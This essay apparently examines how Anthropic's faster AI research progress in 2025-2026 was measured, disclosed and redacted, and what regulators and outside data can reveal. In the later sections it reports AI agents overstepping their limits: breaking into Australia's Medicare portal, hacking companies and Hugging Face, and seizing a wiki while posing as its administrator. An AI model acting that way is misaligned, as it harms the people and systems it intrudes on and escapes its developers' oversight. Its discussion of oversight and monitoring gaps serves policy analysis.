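METR later dated the start of Anthropic's faster progress to about October 2025. In November, Hjalmar Wijk, an AI safety researcher quoted by the LessWrong user wunan, warned that Anthropic might miss such a change. He noted that Anthropic's models had nearly saturated all the company's tests of AI research skill. The heaviest users among its staff reported a median speedup of 2x and a mean above 3x. Wijk suspected these reports were inflated, but thought Anthropic had given "very little evidence ruling out imminent dramatic AI R&D acceleration".

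In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. Because the model had saturated most of the relevant tests, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, mainly criticises that survey. The lowest answer staff could give was that replacement was unlikely, with a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have given the same answer, so even a unanimous result could not have shown that the risk was very low.

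Five of the sixteen participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of them had never answered the question directly, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, though it had only Anthropic's summaries of the conversations. It pointed out that employees may find it harder to give an alarming answer in conversation than in a survey, and that Anthropic had followed up only with those whose answers implied more risk. The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers, since the question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see".

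METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of customer use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. It advised Anthropic to track more leading indicators, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on the inputs to research.

The survey was only about AI replacing people, so even a better survey on that subject would have missed an acceleration. METR pointed out that AI could speed up progress enormously while people still chose the direction of the research. METR later dated the start of the faster trend to about four months before Anthropic wrote its February report.

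Other figures from Anthropic that spring were hard to interpret. It reported that staff felt about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model than Opus 4.6. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety group Redwood Research doubted that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast, and asked whether Anthropic itself believed the figure. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported the eightfold rise in code but warned that it was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

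### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering February to July. It still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence than before. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) notes that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its production software.

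In the public version, Anthropic said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speedup, but thought its models had been a key factor in keeping progress fast since then.

Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR was allowed to read. Its central estimate was a factor of just under 2, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions.

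METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Over a year, that falls short of an exact doubling by only 11 days of progress at the old rate. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Like the lowest answer in the staff survey, the public wording gave an upper limit and no estimate, so a reader could not tell whether Anthropic's research had sped up by a fifth or nearly doubled in speed.

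The public statement may still have been correct. METR's evaluators agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by then. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking it had not. So Anthropic's fault in August was more in leaving out so much doubt than in its conclusion.

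### A warning becomes an admission

Anthropic's public position changed quickly in the autumn. Brinsa recounts that in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, and urged AI companies to slow down. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 that month in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

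Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. An S-1 contains the prospectus a company must provide before it sells shares to the public, including a long list of risks. One risk Anthropic listed was that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its rate of development until after it had happened.

A week later, on 2 November, Anthropic filed an amended version, adding that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until after it occurred. It also told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its policy.

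Companies include many warnings in a prospectus partly for legal protection, so the original sentence alone would be weak evidence that Anthropic had trouble measuring its own progress. The amendment is stronger evidence because Anthropic was reporting something that had happened. The amendment is also the closest any frontier developer has come to describing its own recognition lag.

### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

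METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) three days after that amendment. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had examined Anthropic's records from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

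Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speed-up was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other choices in the analysis, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Across that range, a year's progress at the new pace would have taken between about 13 months and almost three years at the old one.

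The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR gave two possible explanations. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier results, in which case 1.9 is probably too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case comparing them with other companies' models could understate its progress.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

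One researcher said in an interview that staff now tested far more ideas with AI's help, since some had once not seemed worth the day or two of work needed to set up a test. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup, and staff disagreed about how much was due to AI. In informal Slack polls, employees voting with emoji estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra found it striking that this was close to the tenfold speedup her formula implied. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, which seems right given how badly programmers had judged their own speed in its trial.

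### What Anthropic kept private

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions and show where redactions mattered, but it acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

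The redactions cover points on which a sceptic would want evidence, including METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause, its analysis of possible bottlenecks, and Anthropic's forecasts for future models. One Anthropic researcher preferred an explanation other than AI. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) quotes the passage, but Anthropic has blacked out the explanation, so the public can't judge whether it is a good one.

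METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain how to combine it. Publishing everything would therefore not have settled the matter, but it would have let other people assess the evidence themselves. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster.

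By the autumn METR was in one respect freer than it had been in the spring, because it had sole control of its methods and conclusions. Anthropic redacted nothing from the May review, but METR disclosed that the company could have vetoed its publication.

### How unreleased models changed the picture

Anyone who plotted only Anthropic's public models could reasonably have concluded that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress before and after it went on at the old rate. Mowshowitz was always sceptical of this interpretation but considers it valid for the public data.

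A one-off jump and an acceleration look the same at first. Suppose a company normally gains 15 points a year on its index, then releases a model 7 points above the trend. If this was a one-off jump, the company should gain another 7 or 8 points over the next six months. If its pace has doubled, it should gain about 15. The most important evidence is therefore the scores of its next models, which may not have been released yet.

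METR had those scores and plotted each model at the date when most Anthropic employees could use it, to put released and unreleased models on one timeline. The newest unreleased models stayed well above the old trend, which made a lasting change more likely. Including the additional models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier system card for a Claude Haiku model, to about 1.9.

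The unreleased models rule out a jump with no acceleration after it, but not a jump followed by a smaller acceleration. When dprkay redrew METR's graph on that assumption, progress after Mythos was 1.63 times as fast as before, or 1.69 times if the faster progress began ten weeks after staff got the model. dprkay suspects that Anthropic's pace has doubled, but only recently, and was closer to 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026. In that case, Anthropic's public statement in August was true when it was made. dprkay also says the whole pattern could be noise, since the error bars are large.

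Many specialists had expected a smaller change. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. They knew the field but did not have regular access to Anthropic's internal scores, and their surprise suggests that expertise does little to make up for lacking that data.

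### "We have met this threshold"

On 6 November Cotra argued from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, but she may have concluded this too soon. METR compared the latest progress with the trend from March 2024 to October 2025, which included a relatively slow period for Anthropic. The policy also requires comparing it with the fastest progress the company had sustained without much AI help. dprkay reads the new trend as about 29 index points a year, which would make the old one about 15. If Anthropic had once sustained 18 points a year without much AI help, the new pace would be only 1.6 times that, and the company would not yet have observed a doubling.

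Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 three days later. The company said in the system card, dated 9 November, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic planned to publish more soon about the overall trend.

The next day Anthropic filed a second amendment to its prospectus, which said it had now "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, and kept the admission that it had missed an acceleration in the past.

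The system card and the amendment are compatible because, as Zinner points out, the system card is about one model and the amendment is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. But Anthropic did not specify in the amendment which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. It added that it was still assessing the data and what meeting the threshold implied.

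The public could also easily have missed the news. The Associated Press covered METR's finding the day it came out, in a story Scripps News carried as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). But Anthropic's own determination appeared in a revised paragraph of a share prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

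### Did recognition work?

The length of the delay depends on when the acceleration began. Anthropic made its determination about 13 months after the faster trend started, but much of the early speedup probably had causes other than AI. If Anthropic crossed the threshold by 15 July, which METR considers plausible, the delay was just under four months. If the real doubling came only in the autumn, as dprkay suspects, the delay was only weeks. If the doubling had not yet happened on 10 November, Anthropic recognised it early.

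There is a good case that the system worked. Anthropic had set a threshold, gave outsiders unusual access to test whether the company had reached it, and then announced that it had, even though the timing was inconvenient, just before a share sale. Its reliance on forecasts is not in itself a failure. Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence came from "lagging indicators", and the word "expect" in its policy meant that it didn't have to wait for them.

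However, at twice the earlier pace, four months brings as much progress as eight months used to. Part of the delay also had nothing to do with measurement. By 14 August Anthropic thought it plausible that the acceleration exceeded a factor of 2, but it told only METR and published only the more reassuring part of its view. The public did not learn of this doubt for almost three months. A sentence in the public report would have prevented this part of the delay.

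The more serious weakness is that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it was early, late or wrong. The published estimates range from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9, which is nearly triple the pace. Anthropic's determination is more definite, but it rests on unpublished forecasts. Officials would have to trust the company's judgement to act on it, and those who preferred to wait could cite the lack of clear public evidence.

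Part of this problem will get easier with time, because a forecast of a model's scores is much less commercially sensitive once customers are using the model than before it exists. METR has already seen some of Anthropic's forecasts, so it could later compare them with the actual results and report how accurate they were.

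## What can governments and the public see when the strongest models are used only inside companies?

METR could read the evidence that Anthropic kept private, but a committee of the British Parliament could not. On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the passages it had removed from METR's assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the full report or the missing information, on the same commercial grounds as before. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

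### Why internal use leaves few traces

Once a company sells a model, outsiders learn about it without the company's help, because customers complain, academics run tests and rivals study it closely. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model used only by its developer's staff produces none of this evidence. Officials can't reliably find out that such a model exists, let alone what it is used for.

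The same model may also be more capable inside the company than outside. Staff sometimes use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and they can let a model read the company's code, start training runs or direct other models. They can also retrain an internal model as often as they like, since no customer depends on it staying the same. An outside test in January may reveal little about the system doing research in March.

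In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues predicted that companies would use their most advanced AI systems internally before anyone else could use them. They found that this internal use appeared to be ungoverned. They worried that a misaligned system might work on its own successors, and that a company might gain enormous power before anyone outside noticed.

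Their prediction about timing has held up. OpenAI's figures show its researchers running training experiments on Astra-class models from 20 July 2026. The median researcher's daily spending on agents more than tripled between July and late August. Willison (2026) guesses that the rise began when staff got the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. Some models reach only a few customers. In the spring, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 companies, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

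A company's records can also show that a public event had a smaller effect than it seemed to. On 7 August OpenAI restricted research on Astra to more secure computing environments, because the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, Astra-class models' share of the chips fell by 59.2% the following week. But researchers gave more chips to other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall. Someone who knew only about the restriction could easily have thought that OpenAI's research had slowed much more than it did.

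### What companies have to report

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal most directly with internal use. In the European Union, a voluntary code of practice explains how companies can meet the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | Legal duties began in August 2025 |
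| What officials get about internal use | Confidential summaries of risk assessments | Confidential summaries, and a register of large developers | Mainly a general description of the developer's safety process |
| How often | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months | When the developer judges that something material has changed |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

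Both states also require notice within 24 hours if an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The summaries are an official's most promising source for spotting a crunch period, but they have large gaps. Cal OES, the California emergency office that collects them, quotes the duty on its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* as covering "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". So the office gets a summary of whatever the company chose to assess, without the test results, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way to check the summaries in either state's law. Both laws also require developers to review their assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word.

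The public gets less information than governments do. Developers have to publish a transparency report when they release a new model, but not when they start to use one internally. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures. Developers only had to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

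A faster pace of research doesn't count as an incident either. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the events that do, including a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a much higher catastrophic risk. A company could double its pace of progress without causing any of these events.

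Suppose Larkfield were subject to the California law. The analysts' May memo was about speed, so Larkfield could reasonably say that it was not an assessment of catastrophic risk and leave it out of the June summary. If the executives accepted the memo's conclusion in November and included it in a December summary, the state would learn of the acceleration ten months after researchers began using the model. Officials could be three months behind even if a company reported everything promptly.

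European officials would probably know even less about a purely internal model. Kwon and Casper think the AI Act covers most internal use, because building a model into a system for the company's own use counts as putting that system into service. Nobody has tested this reading in court. Companies that have signed the code write detailed reports on a model's abilities when they put it on the market. Before that, officials mostly see the company's general policy and hear about serious incidents.

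A stronger law might still fail if officials don't know what to ask for. A US Senate bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and the models themselves, but the department would first have to know that a company had something worth demanding. New York's register partly solves this by identifying the companies, though not their internal models. In contrast, nuclear regulators keep inspectors at power plants, and drug companies must submit trial plans before testing a new drug on people.

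Employees could fill some of these gaps, but the law protects only some employees. SB 53's special protections cover staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their company must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally and update them monthly on its response. The Larkfield analysts measure research progress, so these protections might not cover them, and a steeper line on a graph is not obviously a danger to the public. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR called on companies to adopt much stronger protections, so that the public could trust them to follow their own policies on unreleased models.

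### Three months to learn of a break-in

Governments may not learn of an AI incident for months, even when it has a clear date and victim. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal, which holds data from the country's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, Information Age reported.

The American state laws would probably not have helped. The prime minister called the direct effects minor, so the breach may not have met California's definition of a critical safety incident. Even if it had, OpenAI would have had to report it to an office in California, not to Australia. The Australian public would not have learned much from that office. It is only required to publish anonymised totals once a year, starting in 2027, according to an analysis from the California Legislature.

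*AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes another case, in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks. In late May they began to pose as one of its administrators. The public heard about this only in September, though OpenAI had apparently known for many months.

Companies don't always know what their own models have done, which limits what a reporting requirement can achieve. Members of Congress complained in a letter published by Rep. Casar's office that Anthropic's models had hacked three companies without Anthropic's knowledge. An acceleration in AI progress is harder to notice than a break-in because no victim complains, and harder to report because staff may disagree about whether it has happened.

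### Testing models before release

Governments can also test models themselves. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement but argues that companies now face one in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July.

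Little is known about how officials reach such decisions. The Washington Post reported that lawmakers from both parties asked what analysis officials had done before restricting Anthropic's models. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the AI testing framework (The Information, 2026, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

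These events show that the government can act fast when it sees a danger. But a test 30 days before release comes late for detecting a crunch period. If Larkfield released its model in July, officials would first see it in June, four months after the model began to speed up research, and they might never see it if Larkfield didn't release it. Strict controls on release could keep officials from seeing a model for even longer, because a company that can't sell its best model still has good reason to use it for research.

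The British government's AI Security Institute tests models and publishes results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that models' success rate on self-replication tests, which measure the skills an AI would need to copy itself to other computers, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tests models by agreement with their developers. Both agencies can discover that a model is good enough to do research, but to find out how much faster a company's research is going, they would also need the company's records and the scores of its unreleased models.

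### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside a company can see how staff use a model as well as what it can do. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught recent incidents, such as OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the trouble began much earlier in development.

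In METR's reviews of Anthropic, greater access gave METR more to tell the public but also gave Anthropic more reason to stop it. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing. The METR team that studied the pace of research that autumn saw far more, but Anthropic redacted most of the team's best evidence.

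On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would have "employee-like access". Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It had recently signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does, and then publish their evidence and conclusions without details that would help competitors or criminals.

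*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for raising an alarm. It proposes starting with how companies monitor their agents, what they allow the agents to do, and whether their models are aligned. These are sensible priorities for safety, but an evaluator could cover all of them without measuring the pace of research. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) also favours assessing a whole company at regular intervals over assessing one model at release. Regular company-wide assessments suit a crunch period better because research can speed up between releases.

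These arrangements still depend on the company's consent. No law in California, New York or the European Union gives an evaluator the right to stay inside a company that wants them to leave.

### Should companies have to publish more?

In March 2025, before the 2026 acceleration in research was public, METR asked the US government to measure how far leading developers had automated their research. It has since published a proposal for better informing the public about the risk of losing control of AI.

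In June 2026, OpenAI also called for a federal framework that would support monitoring of progress toward recursive self-improvement, according to Invezz's *Recursive self-improvement* (2026). In September it went further and called for a legal duty, saying that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" this progress. A member of its research team warned that, by default, only a few companies would see recursive self-improvement happen. Such a duty would also suit OpenAI commercially, because it already publishes figures on this progress and its rivals would have to do the same.

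A duty to publish would have to specify what information companies must release. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose four kinds of information about internal models: what they can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply, and who makes the decisions. They suggest that companies put some of it in public system cards and the rest in private reports to regulators. The information on use is the most valuable for detecting a crunch period, because a model's abilities don't speed up research until staff rely on them.

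One of four options in the *AI 2040 transparency plan* would make almost all AI research public, including algorithms and code, but withhold the trained models and much of the training data. Cotra likes the idea of total transparency, partly because of her own experience. In *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), she complains that before evaluators can share any piece of information, they have to show that it is closely relevant to the risk. This is difficult when nobody yet knows which facts matter most.

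Anthropic objects that such details could speed up its competitors. If so, total transparency could hasten the acceleration that officials want to detect. Secrets are also harder to protect when more people have them. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information.

The objection that disclosure would help competitors is strong for methods but much weaker for results. A rival could copy the ways Anthropic's researchers get the most out of their agents, but learning in August that Anthropic's estimate was "just under 2" rather than "less than 2" would have helped it little. Companies have also published such figures voluntarily. Anthropic released previously unreported internal data in *When AI builds itself* in June, and OpenAI released some of its own in September.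 But methods and results can't always be separated, because the reasons for thinking that AI caused an acceleration may include how researchers use it. A law could require companies to publish their pace of progress and show those reasons only to officials.

The journalist Kelsey Piper has instead called for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. After the hacking incidents, members of Congress asked Anthropic for its logs, and in a second letter from Rep. Casar's office they called its unwillingness to provide what they had requested "deeply concerning". Letters from individual members have no legal force, but a committee can go to court to enforce a subpoena, and a company can't refuse Congress simply because the documents contain trade secrets. However, a court fight can take many months, and a committee has to know roughly which documents it wants. A subpoena would therefore work much better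 for obtaining METR's unredacted report, which certainly exists, than for a general search for signs of acceleration.

### Who could interpret the evidence?

Cotra doubted in 2025 that an office of ten or even fifty people could interpret such evidence quickly. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that the number of people may be less of a problem than their skills. METR needed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks to assess one company. At that rate, about a dozen people could assess five companies every quarter, but they would need the access METR had and enough experience with AI research to tell a real acceleration from a quirk of the scores.

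Few governments have many such people. California sends its reports to an emergency-management office, whose staff have more reason to know about wildfires and cyberattacks than about capabilities indexes. Specialists are stretched as well. Häggström's *The situation we are in* quotes a METR statement that describes METR and similar groups as "woefully under-resourced" and struggling even to read and answer all the safety claims that developers make. METR has since raised commitments of about $71 million, but building experience will still take time.

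In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that it is too early to treat this work as auditing. Auditors check a company's claims against agreed standards, but AI companies rarely make claims precise enough to check, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She therefore wants the evidence published so that many researchers can debate it and work out what the standards should be. The same applies to evidence about the pace of research, since METR's estimates for Anthropic varied widely depending on how it analysed the scores. A regulator who received only one of those estimates could not tell how much it depended on the analysis.

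Governments also tend to consult the same experts. METR works with the UK AI Security Institute, gives technical help to the European AI Office and belongs to California's cybersecurity task force. In September, its president told senators that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have seen AI systems do (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). METR is a good source of such facts, but its team did not foresee the 2026 acceleration. If it misjudged the next one, officials in London, Brussels, Sacramento and Washington could all make the same mistake.

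## Could computing, investment or economic data reveal the shift from outside?

Officials could rely less on METR and the companies if a crunch period showed up in public data. AI research uses chips, buildings, electricity and money, all of which outsiders can partly track. If AI later transformed the wider economy, interest rates, productivity and employment would also change. But the signals that could change early have many other possible causes, and the signals hardest to attribute to something else would appear last.

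### Counting cooling fans

Epoch AI, which tracks how many AI chips manufacturers sell, estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. So the supply of new chips grew more slowly in 2026 than in 2023, even though research at Anthropic sped up.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its staff also measure individual data centres:

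1. They find a site through news reports, building permits or freshly cleared land in satellite images.
2. They look for cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.
3. They count the cooling units and fans, and use the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. Most of that heat comes from the computers, so this shows roughly how much power the computers can use.
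4. They infer the type and number of chips from that power and from what the owner has recently bought.

For example, Epoch used the seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, each with two large fans, to calculate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit implied. But when staff mistook one type of cooler for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they calculated a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. In December 2026 its database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity.

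None of this shows what the chips are used for. Epoch AI sometimes doesn't know which company uses a data centre, or how much of it. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025 and split its computing power that year about evenly between research and customers. But the figures for that split came from reports, not satellite images. Epoch's estimate of Anthropic's capacity relies mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI assessed Anthropic, according to Epoch's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

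If OpenAI moved half of the chips that serve its customers to research, its researchers would have 50% more chips, but satellite images would look the same. Electricity use might not change much either. Customers use AI more at some hours than at others, while training can run at any hour, so a change in the daily pattern of electricity use could be a clue. But Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic already schedules training around peak hours, which would hide much of the pattern.

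Power data would not reveal better algorithms either, because a busy chip draws about the same power whether its software is efficient or wasteful. A law that applies only above a fixed amount of training computation would also fail to account for algorithmic improvements.

Chip data are more useful for ruling out an explanation. If models start to improve faster while a company's chip supply grows at its old rate, extra chips are unlikely to be the cause. But this requires good figures for that company. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending was growing fourfold a year. Someone who knew only this could easily attribute Anthropic's acceleration to extra chips. METR, which saw the company's records, was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

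Chip rental prices might react to the shift within weeks. Todd argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that if AI could do the job of a remote worker, companies would bid up rents towards the value of the work. Todd estimates that a chip that rents for about $2 an hour can run about ten AI workers of GPT-5's ability, while an American office worker costs about $50 an hour. Rents normally fall by about 30% a year as chips improve, but in early 2026 they rose by 30% in four months. Todd thought the rise might be temporary and caused by popular coding agents. Even a lasting rise would show only that AI was worth more to its users, not whether those users were researchers or accountants.

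### Following the money

Companies order data centres and chips long before they use them, so their spending reflects what executives expect. In April, Axios reported that the largest cloud companies would probably spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. In June, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, their capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. But it would have good reason to spend that much whether it expected AI to take over research or just expected more subscribers.

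Revenue shows what customers will pay for. You and Bye (2026) calculate in *An update on AI’s most important number* that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. At that pace it would grow 7.5-fold in a year, compared with 4.7-fold in 2025 and 3.1-fold in 2024. This acceleration is unusual because growth normally slows as companies get larger.

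You and Bye suggest that coding agents may have become good enough for wide use in late 2025, much as chatbots did when ChatGPT came out. In that case, revenue growth should soon slow. Alternatively, each new ability may open another market, and growth could continue for years. Either explanation could hold even if the pace of research has not changed. Accounting also affects reported revenue. Before 2026, $100 of sales through a cloud partner added $100 to Anthropic's reported revenue but only $20 to OpenAI's.

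Revenue could even fall at the start of a crunch period. If Larkfield moved chips from serving customers to running more AI researchers, its sales would fall while its research sped up.

A more direct sign would be a company spending far more on computing for research while its research staff stops growing. Outsiders can see parts of this. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* notes that Epoch keeps a daily archive of the jobs that Anthropic and OpenAI advertise. Spending figures come out much later. In June 2026, The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) cited a report that OpenAI had spent roughly $19 billion on research and development in 2025, so some of that spending was nearly 18 months old. Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses. A company might also hire more researchers during a crunch period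 because AI makes each of them more productive, so continued hiring wouldn't prove that nothing had changed.

### The interest-rate argument

Interest rates could in principle move before AI transforms anything, because investors act on what they expect. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation) should rise sharply if investors expect transformative AI, whether it pushes world economic growth above 30% a year or wipes out humanity.

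People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save, since an extra dollar will matter less to them then. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save either. In both cases lenders become scarcer and borrowers have to pay them more. The simplest version of the argument is a formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth of consumption per person, and ρ is how much people discount the future, including for the chance that they won't live to see it. σ reflects how willing people are to shift consumption between years. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% gives a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives a rate of 31%.

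The effect would be far smaller while investors were unsure. Suppose they are pricing a ten-year bond, and one possibility is that growth will be 1% for eight years and then 30% for two. If everyone were certain of this, the same formula would give a ten-year real rate of 7.8%. If everyone gave it a 50% chance, with growth otherwise staying at 1%, the rate would be about 4.5%. With a 10% chance, it would be about 2.45%, less than half a percentage point above normal. The rate rises slowly at first as the probability increases, because people save mainly for the futures in which they are poorer. Such a small rise would be easy to miss among the bond market's usual movements.

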